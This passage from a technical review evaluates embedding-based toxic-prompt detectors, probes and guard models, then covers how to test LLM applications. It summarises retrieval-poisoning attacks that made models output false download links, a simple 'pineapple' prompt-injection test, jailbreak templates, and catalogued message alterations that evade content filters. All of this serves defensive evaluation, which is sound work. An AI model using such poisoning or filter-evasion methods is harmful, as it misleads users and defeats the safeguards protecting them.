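4. When a user's prompt arrives, take its last token's embedding at every layer and compare it with the concept embedding at the same layer.
5. Give the results to a classifier, a neural network with five layers, which labels the prompt toxic or harmless.

The last token is a sensible choice because these models process text from left to right, so only the last token's embedding can depend on the whole prompt.

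The classifier learns from labelled prompts by minimising cross-entropy. The loss for each prompt is −ln p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. If it calls a harmless prompt toxic with 60% confidence, the loss is −ln 0.4, or about 0.9. At 99% confidence, the loss is about 4.6, so training penalises confident mistakes most. Training doesn't change the language model's weights. But since the classifier learns from one model's embeddings, a developer who changes the model has to train a new classifier, which takes about 90 seconds for 100 passes through the training data.

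### What the classifier receives

Liu and colleagues describe the comparison in step 4 in two incompatible ways. According to the introduction, ToxicDetector computes the inner product of the prompt's embedding and each concept embedding, and keeps the highest value for each layer. According to the method section, it multiplies the two embeddings number by number without adding up the results, and joins the products from all layers. Llama 2 7B, one of the models they tested, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each embedding, so the classifier would receive 32 numbers under the first description and 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers for each concept under the second.

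For the embeddings (2, −1) and (3, 4), the element-wise product is (6, −4) and the inner product is 6 − 4 = 2. The inner product measures how well the embeddings match overall, but loses the information about which dimensions match.

The classifier's reported size of about 300 million parameters is consistent with the method section. Connecting 131,072 inputs to 2,048 units takes about 268 million weights, and the other layers could account for the rest. With 32 inputs, the hidden layers would have to be about 10,000 units wide to reach 300 million parameters, which would be a strange design for so few inputs.

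The method section can't be complete either, because ToxicDetector uses many concept prompts, 680 of which Liu and colleagues checked by hand. Joining the products for 680 concepts would give 89 million inputs, and 300 million parameters would allow only about three units in the first layer. The program must therefore reduce the concepts to one or a few, perhaps by choosing the closest, as the word "maximum" in the introduction suggests. The released code should show how it does this.

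In principle, the concepts add information only if the program compares different prompts with different concepts. If it multiplied every prompt's embedding by the same concept embedding, it would only rescale each input by a fixed factor, which a neural network can learn by itself. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) leaves out the concepts and trains a classifier directly on the last token's final embedding in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 4,096 numbers. Comparing this simpler design with ToxicDetector on the same prompts would show how much the concepts help.

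### Reported results

Liu and colleagues used two datasets. The first, SafetyPromptCollections, has 1,000 harmless prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with chatbots. It also has 1,750 toxic prompts from earlier benchmarks, 250 for each of seven scenarios such as illegal activities, insults and information leakage. The second dataset has 10,000 toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. They tested ToxicDetector with seven open models: Llama 2 (7B and 13B), Llama 3 (8B and 70B), Vicuna 1.5 (7B and 13B) and Gemma 2 9B.

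The main measure is the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of flagged prompts that are toxic, with recall, the share of toxic prompts that the detector flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The six baselines are:

- PlatonicDetector, which uses only the last layer's embedding
- BD-LLM, a small classifier trained to imitate a large language model
- WatchYourLanguage, which asks GPT-4o to judge the prompt
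- OpenAI's moderation service
- Perspective API
- PerplexityFilter, which flags improbable text

| Detector | F1, SafetyPromptCollections | False alarms | F1, RealToxicityPrompts | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicDetector | 0.964 | 1.9% | 0.963 | 2.0% |
| PlatonicDetector | 0.899 | 9.5% | 0.832 | 21.7% |
| BD-LLM | 0.682 | 37.4% | 0.781 | 14.0% |
| WatchYourLanguage | 0.680 | 4.0% | 0.767 | 2.7% |
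| OpenAI moderation | 0.588 | 10.9% | 0.887 | 10.2% |
| Perspective API | 0.528 | 8.0% | 0.867 | 8.5% |
| PerplexityFilter | 0.264 | 49.8% | 0.477 | 51.1% |

ToxicDetector's average F1 on SafetyPromptCollections ranged from 0.945 with Llama 2 7B to 0.971 with Llama 3 70B. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger and newer models have better embeddings. *Prefix Probing* (2025) similarly states that detectors built on a model's internal features are limited by how well that model recognises harm.

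Adding the extra concept prompts from step 2 raised the average F1 from 0.9155 to 0.9557. More than half of this gain came from insults, where F1 rose from 0.814 to 0.970. The average gain in the other six scenarios was 0.02.

Liu and colleagues also put toxic prompts into handwritten jailbreak templates, and F1 stayed at 0.952 and 0.964 on the two datasets. This seems to support their idea that disguising a prompt leaves its underlying concept intact. But they don't report putting harmless prompts into the same templates, so the detector may have flagged the templates rather than the requests inside them.

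ToxicDetector took 0.078 seconds per prompt, about as long as PlatonicDetector and BD-LLM. OpenAI's service, WatchYourLanguage and PerplexityFilter took between 2.2 and 2.6 seconds.

### Problems with the comparison

The published scores show that the tests were small. With Llama 2 7B, the F1 score for information leakage was 0.9615 and the false alarm rate was 4%. These figures fit a test in which the detector caught all 50 toxic prompts and flagged 4 of 100 harmless ones. F1 is twice the number of correct flags divided by the sum of all flags and all toxic prompts, here 100/104. The scores for the other scenarios fit tests of about the same size, and the combined errors match the reported overall accuracy of 96.26%. Together, these tests would contain about 343 toxic prompts, but Liu and colleagues report training on half of the data and testing on the rest, which would leave 875. On RealToxicityPrompts,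 the scores fit 100 toxic and 100 harmless prompts in each of six categories, not 10,000. A measured false alarm rate of 0% on 100 harmless prompts is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%.

A more serious problem is that the harmless and toxic prompts in SafetyPromptCollections came from different sources. Users typed the harmless ShareGPT prompts during real tasks, while researchers wrote or selected the toxic prompts for benchmarks. The two groups probably differ in length, punctuation and style as well as in harm. A classifier could therefore score well by recognising benchmark questions, and training on half of the data gave it plenty of opportunity to learn these differences.

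The training also gave ToxicDetector an advantage over most of the baselines, which use their own definitions of harm. Perspective's results are consistent with it correctly flagging only one of about 50 prompts about information leakage. OpenAI's service caught about 4 and the GPT-4o method about 11. One concept in this scenario is asking for unreleased financial reports, which a classifier for abusive comments isn't designed to flag. The results show that a detector trained on these labels reproduces them better than tools built for other policies, which is useful to know but unsurprising. PlatonicDetector, which came second, probably learned from the same data.

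Liu and colleagues adapted two of the baselines from papers with other aims. The paper behind PlatonicDetector is about the hypothesis that different models develop similar internal representations, and it doesn't propose a toxicity detector. Researchers tested the perplexity filter as a defence against garbled suffixes, but plain toxic prompts are fluent. For information leakage, the area under PerplexityFilter's ROC curve was 0.35, meaning that a random toxic prompt had a 35% chance of scoring higher than a random harmless one. Flagging low-perplexity prompts instead of high-perplexity ones would have worked better in this category.

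The results on RealToxicityPrompts are hard to interpret for three reasons. Liu and colleagues cite them as evidence that ToxicDetector generalises, but it's unclear if they retrained the classifier for this dataset. If they did, the results show that the method works on two datasets, but not that an already trained detector works on new prompts. They also don't name the source of the harmless prompts. The half-sentences in RealToxicityPrompts look nothing like ordinary chat messages, so harmless prompts from ShareGPT would again be easy to tell apart from the toxic ones. Finally, they attribute the higher scores of Perspective and OpenAI's service to training data that probably included this dataset. A simpler explanation, at least for Perspective, is that Gehman and colleagues used Perspective to label the dataset.

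Liu and colleagues chose the similarity threshold by comparing F1 scores on SafetyPromptCollections, so it may fit that dataset too closely. F1 was 0.970 at thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9, but only 0.594 at 0.1. Hardly any new description would pass a threshold of 0.1, so F1 should have been close to the 0.9155 without augmentation. Perhaps the threshold also removed some of the original concepts in this experiment.

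The timings aren't directly comparable either. OpenAI's moderation service and GPT-4o run on remote servers, so their times can include network delay, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. PerplexityFilter's time is puzzling, because computing perplexity takes one run of a model over the prompt, and so does computing the embeddings. It is still reasonable to call ToxicDetector light if the application already runs the model that produces the embeddings. A classifier with 300 million parameters needs about 600 million arithmetic operations per prompt, while a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 14 billion for a single token. But a developer who reaches a closed model through an API would have to run a second model to get the embeddings.

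### Recognising harm or recognising a dataset

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether these classifiers recognise harm or only the style of their training data. They took the last token's embedding at the last layer of seven models and trained a simple classifier on one harmless and one toxic dataset. On held-out prompts from the same datasets, accuracy was above 98%.

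The classifiers detected between 0% and 31% of the prompts in one toxic dataset that wasn't used for training, and between 0.4% and 43% in another. They wrongly flagged between 5% and 21% of the prompts in a new harmless dataset.

A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well on the familiar data, with 84% to 100% accuracy. High accuracy on such a test is therefore weak evidence that embeddings help. Liu and colleagues could easily have run the same check on SafetyPromptCollections.

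In another experiment, GPT-4o replaced the harmful part of each toxic prompt with something harmless and kept the sentence structure. "How do I forge a passport?" might become "How do I renew a passport?" The classifiers still labelled 63% to 92% of these harmless questions as toxic. When GPT-4o reworded the questions, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%, so the classifiers had mostly learned how toxic questions were phrased. Alarming words also caused errors. The classifiers flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained them, such as how to kill a Python process.

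Using a different layer or type of classifier didn't solve the problem. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether a prompt was safe, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time. They concluded that language models understand harm but that classifiers on their embeddings fail to use this understanding. The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion because it used only the original datasets. Asking the models about the passport-style questions would have been a much better test.

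Wang and colleagues tested simpler classifiers than ToxicDetector, each trained on only one toxic dataset. Liu and colleagues combined several benchmarks and used all layers, so their detector may generalise better. But more varied training data doesn't remove the problem. In *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation*, Hassan, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained nine copies of Prompt Guard 2, Meta's small 86-million-parameter classifier, on nine different datasets with about 409,000 prompts in total. Their detector, BAGEL, gives each prompt to a few randomly chosen copies. It shifts each copy's score so that that copy's best threshold is 0.5, averages the scores and flags the prompt if the average exceeds 0.5.

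On five datasets that none of the copies had learned from, BAGEL had an F1 score of 0.757. It missed 34% of the toxic prompts and flagged 31% of the harmless ones. Adding a small model that picks the most suitable copy lowered these rates only slightly, to 33% and 29%. According to Hassan and colleagues, BAGEL still outperformed popular moderation services and most of the larger detectors they tested. ToxicDetector's false alarm rate of 2% is therefore probably not a reliable estimate of its rate on prompts from a new source.

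Small changes to familiar text can also make detectors less accurate. *Toxicity Detection towards Adaptability to Changing Perturbations* (2024) reports that Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service and several other detectors lost between 10 and 45 percentage points of accuracy on perturbed text.

### How many flags are right

Even if ToxicDetector kept its false alarm rate of 2% in use, most of its flags could be wrong. Toxic prompts made up a third of the prompts in the tests on SafetyPromptCollections and half in those on RealToxicityPrompts, while in many applications they are rare. If a share π of all prompts is toxic, and the detector flags a share d of the toxic prompts and a share a of the harmless ones, then

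precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)a).

Suppose 1 prompt in 1,000 is toxic, and a detector catches 95% of toxic prompts and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, which is close to ToxicDetector's performance on RealToxicityPrompts. Out of 100,000 prompts, 100 are toxic, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless prompts. Only 95 of the 2,093 flags are correct, or about 1 in 22.

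The table gives the share of flags that are right for a detector that catches 95% of toxic prompts.

| Share of prompts that are toxic | 10% false alarms | 2% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 83% | 96% | 99.8% |
| 1 in 10 | 51% | 84% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 8.8% | 32% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 4.5% | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 8.7% |

The F1 score changes too, because it depends on precision. With 1 toxic prompt in 1,000, the same detector has an F1 score of 0.09 instead of about 0.96. F1 scores from a balanced test are therefore a poor basis for deciding whether to install a detector. The detection rate and the false alarm rate are more useful, because a developer can combine them with an estimate of how common toxic prompts are in the application.

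*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested embedding-based toxicity detectors as baselines on real social media posts rather than prompts. People labelled 14.6% of 766 posts as toxic. The detectors flagged most of the posts, with precision below 20%. This was barely better than the 14.6% precision that flagging every post would have given.

Whether low precision matters depends on what the application does with flagged prompts. If it refuses them, a false alarm rate of 2% means 1 in 50 harmless requests fails. If it sends them to human reviewers, the reviewers in the example read 22 prompts for each toxic one, which may be practical for a small service but not for one with millions of users. If a more accurate program checks them, a high false alarm rate at the first stage only adds some computation.

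The 3/n rule for failure rates also applies to false alarms, so a developer who needs a false alarm rate below 0.1% has to test about 3,000 harmless prompts without a single false alarm. The prompts should come from the application's own traffic and include some that resemble toxic prompts, such as questions about killing a process, because a classifier can have a very high false alarm rate on these even when its average over ordinary prompts is low.

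### Guard models and probes

A guard model can serve as the more accurate second check. It processes the text separately from the model under test, so it requires running another language model. Like ToxicDetector, a probe is a small classifier that uses embeddings the model under test has already computed. Two studies from January 2026 compare and combine probes and guard models in large commercial systems.

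In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They compared the probes with guard models, which were ordinary Gemini models instructed to classify the prompt. The simplest probe scores each token and averages the scores over the prompt. This works poorly on long prompts because a short harmful request, such as 20 tokens in a test prompt of 900,000, has almost no effect on the average.

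Their selected probe instead looks at every run of ten tokens. If v is a token's score and α is the weight that the probe gives to this token, the score for a run is

Σ αv / Σ α,

and the prompt's score is the highest score of any run. Harmless text elsewhere in the prompt can no longer dilute the result. In the table, look-alikes are harmless questions about security, such as how a past data breach happened.

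| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary prompts | False alarms, look-alikes | Missed, short prompts | Missed, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 25.5% | 11.4% | 55.4% |
| Averaging probe | 1.05% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% |

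The selected probe's false alarm rate is almost ten times as high on look-alikes as on ordinary prompts. When choosing the thresholds, Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because real attacks are very rare. They weighted false alarms on look-alikes less heavily than missed attacks, which seems reasonable for a general assistant but could frustrate people who work in security.

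The paper contains conflicting claims about how probes compare with guard models. One passage says that a variant of the selected probe outperforms all the language models, but in the results the variant has a weighted error of 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for Pro. The selected probe's error is 2.64%. The more careful claim elsewhere, that probes perform comparably, fits the results better. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much.

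Combining the probe with the guard model worked best. The probe classifies a prompt on its own when its score is very low or very high, and sends uncertain cases to the guard model. When the probe sent 8% of the prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error than either classifier alone, although the margins of error overlap.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a similar system at Anthropic, which detects exchanges that seek or give help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its probe monitors both the prompt and the reply as the model writes it, because some exchanges become recognisably harmful only in the reply. At each token, the probe computes a weighted sum of the embeddings from all the model's layers.

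Training such a probe is difficult because the labels apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless question, and only one turns harmful later. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm for the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the probe's score z over 16 tokens and weight each position's loss in proportion to e^z. Positions that look harmless get little weight, so the probe can score the opening as harmless in both exchanges. A confident false alarm gets a high weight, which is appropriate because a single flag stops the reply.

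They also found that the probe got worse as it used fewer layers, which supports Liu and colleagues' decision to use every layer. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that the choice of layer hardly mattered, because they tested layers only one at a time.

In the final system, the probe passes suspicious exchanges to a guard model, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 further trained for this task. The system then combines their scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the guard model at 0.45. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in shadow mode, where it recorded its decisions without acting on them. The probe sent 5.5% of the traffic to the guard model, and the system would have refused 0.05% of the traffic. The table compares the final system with their earlier versions.

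| System | Relative computing cost | Share of traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate guards for prompt and reply | 100 | 0.073% |
| One guard for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small guard, then large guard | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then guard | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The new system saves a lot of computation, but the improvement in refusals is less clear than the paper suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes the original system. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals on a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 more refusals. The team's own version of the old design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and two of the intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

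The share of traffic that the system refuses is an upper limit on false alarms as a share of all traffic, not a false alarm rate, because some of the refused exchanges may be harmful. If 1 exchange in 10,000 is harmful and the system catches 95% of these, then 95 of the 500 exchanges it refuses per million are harmful, or 19%. At the same base rate, a detector with a false alarm rate of 2% would be right about only 0.5% of the exchanges it flags. But the system covers one narrow subject, and a general detector for toxic prompts has to draw many more boundaries, most of them less clear.

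Detectors usually miss more when attackers adapt to them than in tests with fixed prompts. Kramár and colleagues report that their methods don't significantly reduce the success rate of these adaptive attacks.

### Finding the words responsible

ToxicDetector only labels a prompt as toxic or harmless, and Liu and colleagues leave explanations to future work. Attribution methods, which Mehrabi and colleagues used in their masking defence, can point to the words responsible. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Manipulating Prompt Influence in Large Language Models*, present a method that tracks how the model's prediction changes from token to token. After token i, the model assigns a probability pᵢ to every possible next token. To explain why the model prefers a target token over an alternative, the method computes

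rᵢ = pᵢ(target) − pᵢ(alternative)

and credits token i with the change rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁. Suppose the prompt is "She fed both", the target is "cats" and the alternative is "cat". If both have a probability of 0.01 after "fed", r is 0. If the probabilities after "both" are 0.06 for "cats" and 0.01 for "cat", r rises to 0.05, and "both" gets a credit of 0.05.

This forward version needs only one run of the model. A backward version starts with the last token and adds the earlier tokens one at a time, which takes a separate run for each. A third version adds the forward and backward credits together.

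Feng and colleagues look for what they call toxic triggers, which are ordinary words in the prompt, not the optimised trigger sequences from earlier. They use a list of toxic words as targets and all other words as alternatives. Before the model replies, the program replaces the 15% of tokens with the highest credit, about two in a typical prompt, with a meaningless space. On 1,225 prompts known to draw highly toxic text from GPT-2, this lowered the average Perspective score of the output from 0.49 to 0.20. Choosing the tokens with gradients gave 0.24 or 0.26, and a filter based on the word list gave 0.36. The output remained about as fluent as before.

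The experiment shows that the method finds influential words, but not that it can detect toxic prompts. The method blanks 15% of the tokens in every prompt, even a harmless one, and Feng and colleagues tested toxicity reduction only on prompts that elicit toxic text. The word list also limits the method to abusive language, so calm instructions for a burglary would give it no useful target to trace back from.

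Singh and colleagues use a more direct method on the model's output. They remove one token at a time, score the text again with a toxicity classifier, and mark the token as toxic if the score falls far enough. A developer could likewise remove each word in turn from a prompt that ToxicDetector has flagged and run the detector again. If the flag on a question about a Python process disappears without the word "kill", a reviewer can quickly dismiss the flag and add the question to the harmless training data.

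## Testing a complete application

Testing a model or a detector on its own covers only one part of the product that people use. To answer a visitor's question, the cinema's website might search its own pages for relevant passages, combine them with a fixed instruction and the question, send everything to a model, filter the reply and extract the answer with a small program.

A model tested alone can perform better or worse than the complete application. Suppose the model answers 95% of questions correctly when it has the right passage, the search finds that passage for 90% of questions, and the program can read 98% of the replies. Then about 84% of visitors get a correct answer (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98). But if the model writes something offensive in 2% of its replies and the filter catches 90% of these, visitors see offensive text in 0.2% of replies.

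The code around the model also has faults. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) studied ten popular open-source agents, which are applications where a model chooses actions such as running a command. They examined the code that depends on the model's output, such as the lines that parse a reply or start a tool. On average, the projects' own tests ran 44% of these lines and detected 34% of the small faults that the researchers planted in them. The share of lines run ranged from 5% to 93% across projects.

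Xiong and colleagues present this code as especially neglected, but their figures don't quite support that. The tests covered 41% of its branches, the points where a program chooses between paths, and only 37% of the branches in the projects overall. Thin testing seems to be a general problem. Their own test generator found 122 faults in the agents' latest versions, 88 of them previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69. A test of the model alone would have missed all of these. (The generator is far from complete, as it detected only 43 of 250 known older faults.)

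### Inputs and who controls them

A test plan can start with a list of everything that reaches the model and who is able to change it. For the cinema, the list might look like this:

| Input | Who controls it | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The developer | Small edits and rewordings |
| Question | Any visitor | Typos, paraphrases, toxic prompts |
| Film pages | Staff | Missing, outdated or contradictory facts |
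| Reviews that the search retrieves | Any visitor | Text that tries to change the answer |
| Data from the ticket service | Another company | Errors and changed formats |
| Model version | The provider | The whole set of tests, after each change |

The reviews are easy to overlook. The visitor who asks a question may be honest, but the model's input also includes a review that someone else wrote.

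Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, reviewed 157 open-source agents. In 45 of them (29%), they found a way for untrusted material, such as a web page, to influence a later command, tool call or disclosure of data. Most projects (137, or 87%) had conventional tests, but only 8 (5%) had tests for prompt injection, jailbreaks and similar attacks. The 5% may be too low, because half of the projects had tests in a separate category of evaluations, benchmarks and "red-team-like" tests. The team also recorded only what they could see in the code and didn't check whether the protections worked.

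Nearly all the projects (152) offered several ways to perform the same kind of action, so a check on one might not protect another. If visitors can cancel a booking by chat or by voice, the list should include both.

*PROMPTFUZZ* (2024) tests for prompt injection, where text in the input tries to override the developer's instruction. It uses fuzzing, which means automatically generating many varied inputs and watching for failures.

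### Retrieved documents that change the answer

Applications that search documents usually split them into short passages and store an embedding of each. When a question arrives, the program picks the passages with the most similar embeddings and puts them into a template with the question.

In *Human-Imperceptible Retrieval Poisoning Attacks in LLM-Powered Applications*, Zhang, Go and colleagues (2024) showed that a document can contain correct information and still cause a wrong answer. They added a sequence of about 30 tokens to each of 30 documents, including software installation instructions and medication guides. They found the sequences with a gradient-guided search similar to those used to find trigger sequences, so they needed the model's weights. They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained the attacker's version of a crucial detail, such as a false download link.

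The success rate ranged from 83% to 93% and averaged 88.33% on Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 2, each tested with two settings for the randomness of the output. About 57% of the successful sequences still worked in a very different template.

They then tried the attack on ChatChat, a complete open-source application, running Mistral 7B. It succeeded for 20 of the 30 documents (67%), compared with 83% to 87% for the same model outside the application. In four cases the added text disturbed the search and never reached the model. In the other six it reached the model but didn't produce the intended answer. The application was therefore harder to attack than the bare model, but partly by accident, and a different search method could easily remove that advantage. With only 30 documents, the true rate could be from about 49% to 81%.

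*Imperceptible Content Poisoning in LLM-Powered Applications* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a larger study by the same group, reports an average success rate of 89.60% on five models. Across four applications, the attack worked on 72.00% of the content, and the defences tested were ineffective. All the models named in the smaller study are open and now old, so these rates shouldn't be applied to current commercial models.

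A developer can run a much simpler test without any optimisation. They add a sentence to a copy of one review telling the assistant to end its answer with "pineapple", then ask a question that retrieves that copy. If "pineapple" appears, the application follows instructions from its data. If it doesn't, an optimised sequence might still succeed.

### Writing rules and generating tests with PromptPex

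With the inputs listed, the tester needs rules that every output must obey. *PromptPex*, a tool from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, derives such rules from the instruction and then writes tests for them:

1. A language model reads the instruction and lists what counts as a valid input.
2. It extracts output rules, each of which has to be concrete and possible to check separately.
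3. It writes an inverse of each rule, which contradicts the original.
4. It generates test inputs for every rule and every inverse, while keeping to the description of valid inputs.
5. The tool runs the tests on one or more models, and a judging model decides whether each output complies with the instruction.

For the cinema's review template, a valid input is one film review. One rule is "The output is either 'positive' or 'negative'", and its inverse is "The output contains both labels". A test for the inverse might be the review "Gorgeous to look at, dreadful to listen to", which could lead a model to answer "mixed". The inverse only helps to find difficult inputs, and the judge still applies the original instruction.

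The developer can read and correct the rules before any test runs, which may be as useful as the tests. The main example in *PromptPex* is an instruction to label a word's part of speech. The model should return "Unknown" if none of the listed labels fits and "CantAnswer" if it cannot label the word. *PromptPex* reports no conflicting rules in its benchmark, but these two seem to conflict, because a word that fits none of the labels meets both conditions.

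In the evaluation, GPT-5 extracted the rules and wrote tests for 22 instructions. The models under test were gpt-oss, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 1B, and o4-mini was the judge. As a baseline, GPT-5 wrote tests from a detailed request without extracting rules. PromptPex's tests produced more violations than the baseline's on all four models, and the tests from inverse rules produced more than those from the original rules. Both differences were clearest on gpt-oss, the strongest of the four. The paper shows the violation rates only in charts.

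The paper reports that, on average, 89% of the rules were grounded, meaning that the judge could find them in the instruction. To check for missing rules, the team built a second instruction from the extracted rules, ran the baseline's tests on both versions and compared how often the outputs broke the original requirements. Agreement averaged 96.8%, or 99.9% without an instruction for writing in Shakespeare's style, which must therefore have scored only about 32%.

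The 99.9% is less impressive than it looks because it is a cosine similarity, which ignores the overall size of the violation rates. If the original instruction had violation rates of 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% on the four models, and the rebuilt one had rates twice as high, the cosine similarity would still be a perfect 1.

More violations also don't always mean better tests. Each test ran only once per model, so some violations may be due to chance. The check for invalid test cases relied on PromptPex's own description of valid inputs, which the paper applies inconsistently. In one passage, it treats made-up words as invalid inputs for the labelling task, but in another it praises the tool for using made-up words while keeping to valid inputs.

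A larger limitation is that the judge is given the instruction and the output but not the input. It can check that "negative" is a permitted answer, but not that it is the wrong answer for a review full of praise. Three of the four published rules for the labelling task depend on the word being labelled, so the judge can't fully check those either. Developers have to add the correct answers themselves. The tool also doesn't handle retrieved documents or conversations with several turns, so it tests the instruction rather than the whole application.

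PromptPex also can't find requirements that the developer never wrote down. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models met 60 plausible requirements across three tasks, with and without stating them in the prompt. One such requirement was reminding travellers about visas. In 41.1% of cases, models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. They did well on unstated format requirements, but the share fell to 22.9% for requirements that apply only in certain situations.

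Accuracy fell by up to 19% as the list of requirements in the instruction grew, so the instruction shouldn't include every requirement, and the tests should also cover those it leaves out. If the cinema's assistant must never promise a refund, the tests should check this even if the model already complies without being told.

### Metamorphic testing

Metamorphic testing can check software without a known correct answer. It runs the software on an input and on an altered version of it, then checks whether the two outputs are related as expected. The cinema's developer may not know the right summary of a film's reviews, but listing the same reviews in a different order shouldn't change the overall verdict. Other alterations should change the output, such as adding "not" to "I would recommend it", which should flip the label.

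In *MTTM*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to filters that block abusive text, spam and pornography. They read 2,000 messages from real users to learn how people try to get past such filters. Of the 1,476 toxic messages, 121 contained deliberate alterations, which the team sorted into eleven kinds. Six change characters, four change words and one surrounds the message with harmless text. Each kind gives a relation in which the filter should classify the message the same way before and after the change.

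The tests used only messages that a filter had caught in their original form. The error rate is the share of altered messages that the filter then let through. These are the results for abusive text:

| Filter | Language | Originals caught | Average error rate | Highest error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Perspective | English | 80% | 56% | 83.9% |
| Baidu | Chinese | 65% | 18% | 38.0% |
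| Huawei | Chinese | 39% | 46% | 77.4% |
| Academic model | English | 40% | 75% | 91.2% |

The averages leave out one kind of change that fooled none of the filters. On spam, the highest rates were 52.2% for Baidu (the abstract gives 51%) and 82.5% for Huawei. These numbers are outdated, since they describe services from 2023 or earlier. They also can't be used to rank the companies, because Google's filter received English messages and the other two received Chinese ones.

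The column of originals caught shows that Huawei's filter missed 61% of the abusive messages before they were altered, but its error rate does not include these misses. All the messages were toxic, so a filter that blocked every message would have a perfect score. The same alterations therefore need to be tried on harmless text.

That gap also affects the paper's most encouraging result. Wang and colleagues retrained their own classifier after adding 300 altered messages that had fooled it. Its error rates fell from 12–81% to 0–5.9%, while its accuracy on unaltered text barely changed (91.5% before, 91.2% after). But all 300 new messages were toxic, so the classifier may have learned to treat odd spelling as a sign of abuse. If so, it would block harmless messages from people who type badly. The tests after retraining also used the same kinds of alteration, so they don't show how it would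 handle new ones.

### A budget for repeated runs

Since outputs vary from run to run, a modest plan might be

200 tests × 10 runs × 2 model versions = 4,000 calls.

The 200 tests could include 80 from output rules (four for each of 20), 60 that form 30 metamorphic pairs, 30 with altered documents and 30 from past failures. If requests and replies are about as long as those in Zhang and colleagues' retrieval tests, 4,000 calls would use about 2.4 million tokens of input and 0.5 million of output. A judging model could add another 4,000 calls, so it makes sense to check simple rules, such as whether the reply is one word, with an ordinary program. An agent that calls its model five times per task would need 20,000 model calls.

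Ten runs are enough to catch frequent failures but not rare ones, and comparing two versions on ten runs each can easily show a change where there is none. Suppose a test fails 10% of the time under both versions. The chance of no failures in ten runs of the old version is 0.9^10, or 35%, and the chance of at least one failure in ten runs of the new version is 65%. There is therefore about a 23% chance that the test will seem to have broken. If all 200 tests were like this, about 45 would look like new failures.

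If a test never fails in ten runs on one version, it has to fail about five times in ten on the other before the difference is unlikely to be chance. The tester can use the first 4,000 calls to find the 20 tests whose results changed most, then run each of these another 50 times on each version. Those 2,000 extra calls give much firmer evidence about these tests.

### Finding the component at fault

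To sort the failures, the application has to record the retrieved passages, the overall input, the raw reply, the filter's decision and the final answer. Suppose a visitor asks about step-free access and gets a blank reply. If the right page is missing from the overall input, the search failed. If the page is there but the raw reply is wrong, the instruction or the model is at fault. If the raw reply is right, either the filter wrongly blocked it or the program that extracts the answer lost it.

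Running the same input on other models can help show whether a failure comes from the instruction or the model. If four different models misread a sentence in the same way, rewriting it is probably easier than finding a model that reads it correctly.

A tester can feed saved replies to the filter and the extraction program without calling the model again. These tests cost almost nothing and normally give the same result each time. They should include replies that are empty, cut off or wrapped in extra text. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends automatic format checks and a parser that handles malformed replies without crashing. Some providers also offer a mode that guarantees the format, though a well-formed reply can still be wrong.

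Developers seem to test the predictable parts of an application much more than the instructions to the model. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 39 frameworks for building agents and 439 applications. Over 70% of the testing effort went to predictable parts such as tools and workflows, less than 5% went to the part where the model plans, and instructions appeared in about 1% of the tests. These figures probably overstate the neglect, because a single test function can run an instruction on hundreds of inputs, and teams may evaluate instructions outside the code they publish.

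There is much less evidence about commercial teams. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) reports interviews with 19 people who build or evaluate LLM products, and *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) reports interviews with five. Interviews can uncover problems that aren't visible in code, but these samples are too small to show how common any practice is.

### Regression tests after a model update

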